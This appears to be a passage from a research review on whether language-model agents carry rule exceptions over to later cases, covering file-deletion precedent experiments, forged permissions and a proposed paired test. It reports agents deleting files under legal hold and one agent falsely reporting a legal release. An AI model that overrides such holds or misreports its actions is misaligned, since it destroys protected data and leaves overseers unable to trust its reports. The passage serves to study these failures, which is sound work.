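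Recording the reason for an exception may do little if the record stays with the old case. In the precedent experiment, agents deleted the second file even though the notice lifting the first file's hold was already in their history. Writing each item's current status next to it worked much better, removing at least 87 per cent of the effect in every model tested. But a system that knows the true status could block the forbidden action directly. None of these studies tested whether a written reason for breaking a rule stops agents from breaking it again. Someone other than the agent should keep the record, because one agent deleted a held file and reported a legal release. Agents also need a way to verify the record, because a forged permission persuaded some of Zhang's agents when a peer's example didn't.

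There is less evidence on whether agents return to a rule after breaking it. In PAVE, most agents started complying again soon after leaving the fire, and few late commuters copied the jaywalkers, but an exception made for a fire has an obvious end. The favour experiments can't show whether agents would have gone back to asking for review, because the reviewer never came back. Yehia and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies of language-model societies they discuss examined whether compliance recovers after enforcement stops partway through a simulation.

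The paired design could test this directly. One group of agents would break a rule during an emergency and see that it helped, while another would face the same emergency without the rule. Both would later meet a similar case in which the rule applied and the emergency was over. If the first group broke the rule more often, the difference would measure how much the exception had carried over to cases without an emergency.
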